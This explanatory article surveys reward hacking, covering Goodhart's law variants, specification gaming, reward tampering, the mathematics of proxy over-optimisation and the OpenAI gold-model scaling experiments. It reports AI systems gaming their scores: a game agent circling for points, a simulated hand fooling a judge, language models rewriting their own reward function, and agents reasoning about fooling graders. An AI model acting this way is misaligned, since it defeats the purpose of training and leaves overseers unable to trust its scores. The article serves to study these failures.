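# Reward hacking: how optimising a proxy score goes wrong in chemistry, search, forecasting and language models

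## What reward hacking is

Reward hacking is a failure in AI training in which a system earns a high score in a way that does not serve, and sometimes damages, the purpose of the score. Developers train modern AI systems largely by scoring what they do and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is almost always a stand-in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and check the result), which stands in for code that works. Such a stand-in can work well until developers train a system to score highly on it.

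The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play it. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

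Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute this in *Specification gaming* to badly designed reward shaping. Reward shaping means giving partial rewards on the way to a goal so that the goal is easier to learn. Because targets earned points, the highest-scoring behaviour no longer included finishing.

### The training loop

The boat agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that the actions that led to more reward become more probable. What OpenAI wanted, a fast finish, was the *true objective*. The points were the *proxy reward*, the measurable score that training raises instead. The *evaluator* is anything that turns behaviour into a score. Here it was the game's scoring code, but it can also be a person with a rating form. The *policy* is the system under training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability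 to each possible action or output. The *optimiser* is the algorithm that adjusts the policy to raise the proxy reward. It receives information about the true objective only through the evaluator's scores, so it reinforced the boat's behaviour in the lagoon because that behaviour scored well.

Language models go through the same loop, with prompts instead of game screens and written answers instead of steering. Most of their evaluators are either *reward models* or *verifiers*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how a reward model is usually built. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, bases that prediction only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent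 chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance. When an answer has a checkable result, developers can instead use a verifier, which applies fixed rules or runs code. Examples include unit tests and programs that compare the last line of a mathematical solution with the known answer.

Developers can also vary how strongly they optimise for the score, which is called the *optimisation pressure*. More training steps increase it. So does best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws n answers to the same prompt, has the evaluator score them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The evaluator has no influence when n = 1, but when n = 1,000 the chosen answer may have beaten the other 999 either because it is very good or because the evaluator badly overrated it.

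To measure how far training has moved a policy, researchers use *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For each answer the trained policy produces, take the probability it now has, divide by the probability it had under the starting policy, and take the logarithm; the KL divergence is the average of these. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. An answer whose probability has gone from 1 percent to 50 percent contributes the logarithm of 50, about 3.9, each time it comes up. Training with a reward model commonly maximises

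average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β is a number the developer chooses. A change in the policy then pays only if it brings in more reward than the added divergence costs. The penalty keeps the policy near a starting model whose outputs are at least familiar, though it contains no information about which departures are good ones.

### Goodhart's law

Economists had met the same problem with targets decades earlier. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the first reference to "Goodhart's Law" to a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of his own account, explains that central banks began in the early 1970s to guide policy by measures of the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these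 relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had picked were the worst affected. Goodhart concluded that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited observations to support it.

The version most people now quote comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

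Neither wording explains why the relationship collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms by which it can, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and keeps the options that score high on it.

In the *regressional* variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest readings also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Suppose the goal and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. An option that reads 4 on the metric then has an expected true value of 2. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule supplies the correction, while Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be true, because halving every reading corrects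 the forecasts but leaves the ranking unchanged. In this simple model, a higher reading still means a higher expected value, so the only harm is that the chosen option tends to be worse than its reading suggests.

*Extremal* Goodhart is a more serious problem, in which the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it, where hard selection leads. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so a rule that links its readings to storm damage fails in the worst storms. Sometimes the regulator's model was only an approximation, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the model was right for the ordinary range, but the world behaves differently at the extreme. Data from the ordinary range may give no warning of either problem.

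In the *causal* variant, someone acts to raise the metric and thereby breaks its connection to the goal: a teacher who alters the marks in the grade book has taught nobody anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) carries the idea over to language models. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to credit length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. (Manheim and Garrabrant would be stricter here. They reserve "causal" for interventions and put mistakes that arise from selection alone under the first two variants.)

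The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own aims. In the usual example, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this variant out of its experiments because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate an evaluator, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were. Rogero has since reported AI agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader, so that limit no longer applies.

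The boat race fits the extremal variant best. When people played normally, higher scores probably did go with better racing, but circling a lagoon is far from normal play. The variants often occur together, though, so real cases are seldom easy to classify.

### Neighbouring failures

A boat that misses a turn because it steers badly is making an ordinary mistake, not reward hacking, because its score suffers along with its racing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear case of such a mistake, in which an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world got stuck near the top of the map when the researchers flipped its view upside down. Further training tends to remove a mistake that lowers reward, but it makes a hack more frequent because the hack earns reward. A single wrong answer that an evaluator passes by accident is not yet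 a hack either. Wang and colleagues reserve the term for cases where optimisation systematically shifts probability towards outputs that score well but serve the true objective worse, a condition that Skalse and colleagues have defined formally.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Running to the end had earned as much as getting the coin throughout training, and was apparently easier to learn. This differs from reward hacking because the evaluator had no flaw to exploit. The simplest way to tell the two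 apart is by the score at the moment of failure. The boat in the lagoon was beating human players on points, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets nothing. Shah and colleagues paired their sphere-visiting agent with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent kept following the bot even as its own reward, which it could observe, fell further below zero.

The remedies differ too. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Varying the courses would do little to fix the boat's behaviour if every course still rewarded hitting targets rather than finishing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a developer may face both problems at once, if the reward is flawed and the system also generalises it badly.

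The boundaries of reward tampering are harder to define. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers the whole process that produces a reward: the scoring program, the information that feeds it, and any channel through which users update it. In its running example, an agent pushes objects into a goal area on a grid, earning a point for each diamond there and losing a point for each rock. The agent could tamper by rewriting the program so that rocks earn points, or by feeding the program a false picture of the grid. The paper's definition of tampering excludes ordinary exploitation of a loophole, which leaves the whole process intact.

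Other authors classify tampering differently. Krakovna and colleagues, including Everitt, discuss it as one part of specification gaming, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The behaviours may also be connected in practice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1 percent of trials, and the curriculum was too artificial to show much about how often ordinary training would produce the same behaviour. The boundary is also blurred for coding agents, because the tests that score their work may be in files they can edit.

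"Specification gaming" overlaps almost entirely with reward hacking, and many authors use the terms interchangeably. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This definition also covers cases outside machine learning, such as a student who copies homework. They count the training environment as part of the specification, so the definition includes a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking.

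A model that cheats at chess after a user tells it to win has gamed the user's specification, but the user gave it no reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls this "task gaming" and argues for keeping "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a flawed reward during training. Task gaming and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Training can reward flattery, even though flattery does not cheat on any stated task, and a model can learn to cheat from documents that describe cheating. So a model that cheats in a test may have learned to do so from a faulty reward, but the test alone cannot show that.

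### What the evaluator leaves out

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a robot that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They could also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up, but each new condition constrains only one more feature of the result. The same problem can occur when a person judges the result. In another experiment, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to the human judge to be grasping it.

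Learned evaluators have unintended flaws. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained on it began to mention them.

Wang and colleagues describe the general situation as compression. Whether an answer is what people want depends on many features, but the evaluator reduces them to one number, so very different answers can receive the same score. If a valid proof and a fabricated one score equally, optimisation does not favour the valid one, and the fabricated one is often easier to produce. The evaluator checks only some features of an output, and optimisation can change the rest in any way that raises the score. In CoastRunners, finishing the race was one of the unchecked features.

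## Why maximising an imperfect score can lower the thing it stands for

Training on an imperfect score often brings part of the improvement a perfect score would bring and does no harm, even to features the score overlooks. For the true objective to fall while the score rises, something else has to go wrong. Selection may find outputs with huge scoring errors instead of good outputs, or the score may omit something that competes with what it counts. A policy can also use up the changes that improve both the score and the true objective, leaving only changes that improve one and worsen the other.

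### Selecting for error

The mildest case is the regressional one. Suppose, as before, that true value and independent noise follow bell curves centred on zero, but now each has a standard deviation of 1. If a developer draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average about 4.6, of which only half, about 2.3, is true value.

Even so, the selection did a lot of good, since an average answer has a true value of 0. Harder selection does more good. The best of 10 answers has an expected true value of about 1.1, the best of 100 about 1.8 and the best of a million about 3.4. (A perfect evaluator would get 3.2 out of 1,000 answers.)

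Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 over all answers, but only about 0.24 among answers that score above 4.6. The evaluator can hardly tell which of these top answers are better, although as a group they are far better than average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also let the error depend on the true value. Write a for the variance of true value, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. When both follow bell curves and selection is strong, each extra point on the score threshold raises expected true value by about

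(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as in the example. It is negative only if c is below −a, when worse answers tend to have errors that raise their scores by more than enough to offset being worse. Choosing answers with higher scores would then lower expected true value from the start. With bell curves alone, expected true value follows a straight line as the score increases, so it cannot first rise and then fall.

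Maximising an imperfect score can lower true value when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve near the middle but has far more extreme values. If a score is the sum of a true value that follows the standard bell curve and an error that follows this t-distribution, an error above 100 is nearly four times as likely as a true value above 5. An enormous score is therefore best explained by an enormous error on an ordinary answer. The expected true value is about 1.0 for an answer that scores 3, 0.4 for one that scores 10 and 0.04 for one that scores 100. If the errors also followed the standard bell curve, the expected true values would be 1.5, 5 and 50.

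Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score threshold eventually brings expected true value back to the average of unselected options, but not below it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that optimisation stays useful when true value has the heavier tail.

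A penalty on KL divergence keeps the policy close to its starting point, but it does not always prevent this. Suppose some exploit scores a million points and the starting policy produces it once in 10¹⁸ answers. A new policy produces it once in 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before, so the other 99,999 answers are no better or worse. Its average reward is 10 points higher, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.0003, because KL divergence weights the huge change in the exploit's probability by how rarely the new policy produces it. Kwa and colleagues show that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy like this exists for any reward target and any limit on KL divergence, however small. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. It cannot happen with light-tailed scores, because a small divergence then allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent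 of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

Training may not find such a policy. With an ordinary penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, in which case true value may grow too. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target. There, a policy can raise its score by making a rare exploit more extreme, and once the score is large, losing some ordinary quality reduces it only slightly.

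They also checked whether actual reward models have heavy tails. They used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The larger one also scored 16,000 answers from a chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found no way to gain many points at a small KL divergence. A policy that gave the best string one time in a hundred would gain less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are only modestly reassuring, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors in them.

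It also leaves a puzzle. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality does fall when developers optimise hard against a reward model, which light-tailed, independent errors should not cause. The likely culprit, in the view of Kwa and colleagues, is independence. Their counterexample has an evaluator that is right on average at every level of quality. It scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but makes large errors on middling ones, those with true values between −1 and 1. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling answers that got lucky. (The paper puts the limiting true value at 0. It should be 1, since the better middling answers need less luck, but the point survives: harder selection stops helping.)

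When the error depends more strongly on true value, the result can be worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi build a case in which true value averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and large errors go mostly to answers of low value. Selecting for a high score then drives true value towards 0. In one version, answers that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. Oddly, true value falls faster here when the error has a lighter tail, so a developer cannot judge the danger from the shape of the error distribution without also knowing which answers get the large errors.

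### What the score leaves out

A score can also do harm even if it contains no error. Suppose a system has a budget of 10 units to split between two features, a and b. True value is √a + √b, so both features matter and each has diminishing returns. The score measures a perfectly but ignores b.

| a (the score) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
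| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At a = 1 the system has too little a, so a small transfer from b to a gains about three times as much value as it loses, and the score is an excellent guide. At a = 5 the gain and the loss are equal. Beyond that point every further transfer lowers the true value, yet the score still rises by the same amount for each unit. A designer who tested the score early on would have found that it tracked true value closely.

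Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this effect. In their model, a person cares about several attributes, but the proxy depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but uses more of a limited resource. If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise a measured one, and score higher.

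That alone need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which pursuing any fixed proxy of this kind to its limit eventually takes true value below a given level, whatever algorithm does the optimising. The first is that, for any level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns of the kind in the table, together with some technical requirements, are enough to meet the first condition.

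The size of the loss depends on how true value is calculated. In the table, the loss is limited because true value is still 3.16 when b reaches 0. With logarithms instead of square roots, true value would fall without limit as b approached 0. With a simple sum, a + b, every split would be worth 10, so ignoring b would do no harm. The theorem also assumes that the measured and unmeasured attributes draw on a common resource, so the argument does not apply where a system can improve one without taking from the other.

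In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, and revenue is by far the easiest of the four to measure. In their simulation the designers reward revenue and engagement quality; total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens when they reward any other pair of attributes. The quantities are made up, not taken from a real platform. The paper's 2020 meta-review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, recorded doubts about how far the results apply to real systems and a complaint that the conditions were hard to interpret.

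Economists had worked through much of this with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, took up a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. (The article also mentions a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who passed test answers to pupils in 1989 to improve a performance rating, which is closer to the boat in the lagoon.)

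In the standard models of the time, pay served to motivate work and share risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that it also affects how workers divide their attention among tasks. In their model, how burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, so paying more for one task draws effort away from the others. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some of that care, the best contract is a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all effort into punctuality. This holds even though punctuality is valuable and measurable, and even if the builder does not mind risk.

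The result depends on the builder being willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner asks. It also depends on the tasks competing for effort. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding the basic skills would help with both. For a language model, the closest equivalent to a flat fee is probably to use the starting model without further training, which makes sense only if that model already does the job acceptably well.

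*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this line of work to AI. Employers rarely write contracts that cover every circumstance, because doing so is too costly or impossible. The paper argues that designers of reward functions face the same problem, so they should plan for a gap between the reward and what people want instead of treating each gap as a drafting mistake.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) goes further and calls reward hacking a "structural inevitability" wherever an evaluator covers fewer dimensions of quality than the true objective has. It adds a useful index that predicts, for each dimension, whether training will push it up or down and how badly. Researchers can seldom calculate such an index for human contracts, but they can inspect a reward model to see how its score responds to each feature. The paper also concludes that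 hacking grows without bound as AI agents gain tools. This assumes that the ways quality can go wrong multiply with each combination of tools, while evaluation effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. The assumption is a plausible guess about how developers work, but the proof depends largely on it.

### When only trade-offs are left

The limited resource can be probability, as well as money, effort or attention. Every policy has a fixed amount of it to divide among its outputs, because probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model can answer a question carefully, showily or badly, and these answers have true values of 10, 8 and 0. The evaluator scores them 8, 10 and 0, so its only mistake is to swap the top two.

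A policy that gives each kind of answer a third of the time has an average true value of 6. The change that raises its average score fastest shifts probability from bad answers to the other two kinds, with more going to showy answers than to careful ones. By the time the bad answers are gone, 56 percent of answers are showy and 44 percent are careful, and the average true value has reached 8.9. After that, the score can rise only by replacing careful answers with showy ones. Training ends with only showy answers, a perfect average score of 10 and a true value of 8, which is higher than at the start but lower than the 8.9 reached partway through.

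*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the downturn for reinforcement learning generally. The paper describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's *return*, the reward it collects on average, is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. Return is therefore a linear function of the frequencies, so a reward function amounts to a direction in the space of policies, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its return.

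The possible occupancy measures fill a solid with flat sides. Its corners belong to policies that always take the same action in the same state. In the example with three answers, the solid is a triangle with one corner for each kind of answer. Suppose an optimiser starts somewhere inside and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. As long as the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the true return rises too. Eventually the path reaches a side, where some frequency is zero and can't go lower. The optimiser then has to move along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true return.

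True return can fall along the wall only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line at right angles to the wall. In the three-answer example, these angles are about 22 and 11 degrees, so the proxy was fairly accurate but not accurate enough to rule out a fall. A proxy that points closer to the true reward is safer because fewer walls can make true return fall.

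Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the gain in the proxy per unit of distance never increases along the path. Each turn takes the optimiser further from the proxy's direction, so a step can more easily raise the proxy slightly while lowering the true return. The danger therefore grows with optimisation pressure. Many early changes, such as no longer giving bad answers, raise both the proxy and the true reward, but most of the changes that remain later move the two in opposite directions.

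The researchers tested how often the downturn occurs in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and sets of states with random transitions. True return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 trials. This figure depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, and the proxies ranged from nearly the same as the true reward to largely unrelated, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models. The result does show that the downturn is common but not universal. Larger gaps between the proxy and the true reward made the downturn worse, as the geometry predicts. The number of available actions also had a marked effect on its size, while the number of states made little difference. Real training only roughly follows the steepest path, but the account is specific enough that the researchers could use it to derive a rule for when to stop training.

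### Proxies that cannot go wrong

It would help to have a proxy that could never fail in this way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this idea. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no two policies in the set allow this, the proxy is *unhackable*.

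Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room. It gives no credit for a clean kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. For a proxy to be unhackable, the details it leaves out must together matter no more than any single thing it includes. If the owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that rewards all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less to the owner.

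If the robot can act at random, even the safe proxy, which ignores the kitchen, fails. Consider a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time. It earns 0.9 points on the proxy, and its true return is 1.9. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else earns 1 point on the proxy, and its true return is also 1. Replacing the first robot with the second raises the proxy score but nearly halves the true return.

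Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. In all other cases the two rewards point in different directions, so some direction lies within 90 degrees of the proxy and more than 90 degrees from the true reward. A policy with room to move in every direction can take a step that way, which raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, does not prevent this, because both sets still leave room to move.

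The theorem proves only that a harmful increase exists. It does not show that an optimiser will make that change, that the loss will be large, or that training would ever visit the policies involved, so it does not prove that training on an imperfect reward must end in reward hacking. In the three-answer example, the proxy was hackable from the beginning, yet training on it first raised true value from 6 to 8.9, and even the final policy was better than the starting one. Virtually every proxy that Karwowski and colleagues tried was also hackable by this definition, yet four times out of five they saw no downturn.

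The definition is also symmetrical, so it counts some pairs as hackable that nobody should worry about. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that would solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A dishwashing reward would rank this policy too low, which makes the reward hackable, even though the robot is unlikely to find that policy. They acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Elsewhere they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and therefore cannot be safely optimised. For practical purposes, the first claim follows from the theorem, but the second needs evidence about which policies training actually finds.

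Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies are restricted to a finite set containing at least two with different behaviour, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment is one such set. The proof gradually changes the true reward into another that reverses the order of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before it can change places, and the reward at the first tie serves as the proxy. It no longer distinguishes two policies that the true reward ranks, but it puts no pair in the wrong order.

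Constructing a proxy in this way requires knowing the true reward, which the designer doesn't. The result also doesn't help much with a language model that samples its words, because the model can shift its probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts. But the result does show that the impossibility comes from combining an imperfect proxy with complete freedom of behaviour, and a designer can limit that freedom.

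### The proxy compression hypothesis

A recent survey by Wang and colleagues tries to bring these strands together with its *proxy compression hypothesis*, which attributes reward hacking to three interacting forces. Objective compression reduces many features to one score. Optimisation amplification is the search pressure that pushes a policy towards outputs the evaluator overrates, especially where a shortcut earns a high score more easily than doing the task. Evaluator–policy co-adaptation arises when developers keep adjusting both the policy and the evaluator, and the two come to share blind spots.

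Compression is much the same idea as the omitted attributes of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and amplification is another term for optimisation pressure. The hypothesis does connect them to cases the older models were not built for, such as fabricated reasoning that ends in a correct answer. It also explains why ties matter. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, merging two policies into a tie is the harmless kind of simplification, but a fabricated proof that ties with a valid one takes less effort to produce, so optimisation favours it. This suggests testing any evaluator by looking for pairs of outputs that score alike and checking which takes less effort to produce.

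But compression into a single number cannot fully explain the problem, because in Wang and colleagues' notation the true objective also assigns each answer a single number. A score that ranked all answers in the right order would be safe to maximise, however many features it combined. The damage depends on which distinctions the evaluator loses and how it gets others backwards, and the hypothesis offers no measure of either. It also offers no theorem, and no threshold beyond which true value should start to fall. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe reward hacking as an "inevitable consequence" of optimising under such a bottleneck. Independent bell-curve errors are a counterexample, because the score loses information but true value keeps rising however hard one selects on it.

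Co-adaptation is the most distinctive part, because the other models in this literature mostly hold the evaluator fixed, whereas developers often retrain a reward model when they notice a policy exploiting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are among the few who let the proxy change. They find that each round improves true value if a person keeps switching the proxy to whichever attributes currently matter most, the system wastes no resources, and it moves slowly enough between updates. In the budget example, that would mean rewarding a only up to 5 units, or rewarding b whenever it fell behind. Wang and colleagues instead expect repeated updating to stabilise blind spots. The two views differ mainly over what the person updating the proxy can see. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this person knows when b has begun to suffer, but if an evaluator is retrained on judgements that overlook b, its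 scores will still leave b out.

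## How the gap between score and true quality grows during training

To find where true quality starts to fall, researchers have to keep measuring it as they increase the proxy reward. For a language model, that means paying people to judge answers at every stage, and it takes many judgements to detect the small differences. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this in their 2022 paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by using a model instead of human judges.

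### The gold-model experiment

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers called the gold model. An answer counted as truly better if this model scored it higher. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a GPT-3-family language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The optimisation did not use these gold scores, so they showed how much of each gain in proxy score was real.

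The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold score over that policy, in standard deviations. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how fast the losses build up. The values differ between the two methods and between proxies. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on a KL penalty, for which researchers use the same letter.)

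This example uses best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2. Choosing the highest-scoring of 22,000 answers improves quality no more than choosing from 6, and choosing from 24 million gives no improvement over taking the first answer. In general, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out, so its decline is more gradual.

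The researchers fitted these curves to data rather than deriving them from a theory, and the second has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, and only β shrank as they grew. In Gao and colleagues' interpretation, based on Goodhart's law, regressional error lowers α by making the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the outset. They attribute β mostly to extremal error, which arises as optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. On this reading, the main advantage of a larger proxy is that it is more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

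More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxy models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both.

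KL divergence was a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it for the same improvement. Some of a policy's movement may be unrelated to reward, adding divergence without raising either score. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

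The smooth curves are averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, and the gold model scored it far lower. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than the sponge. Few people would agree with that ranking, which illustrates the main limit of the design. The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment cannot detect a policy exploiting flaws that the proxy and gold models share.

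### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same hump-shaped curve for them.

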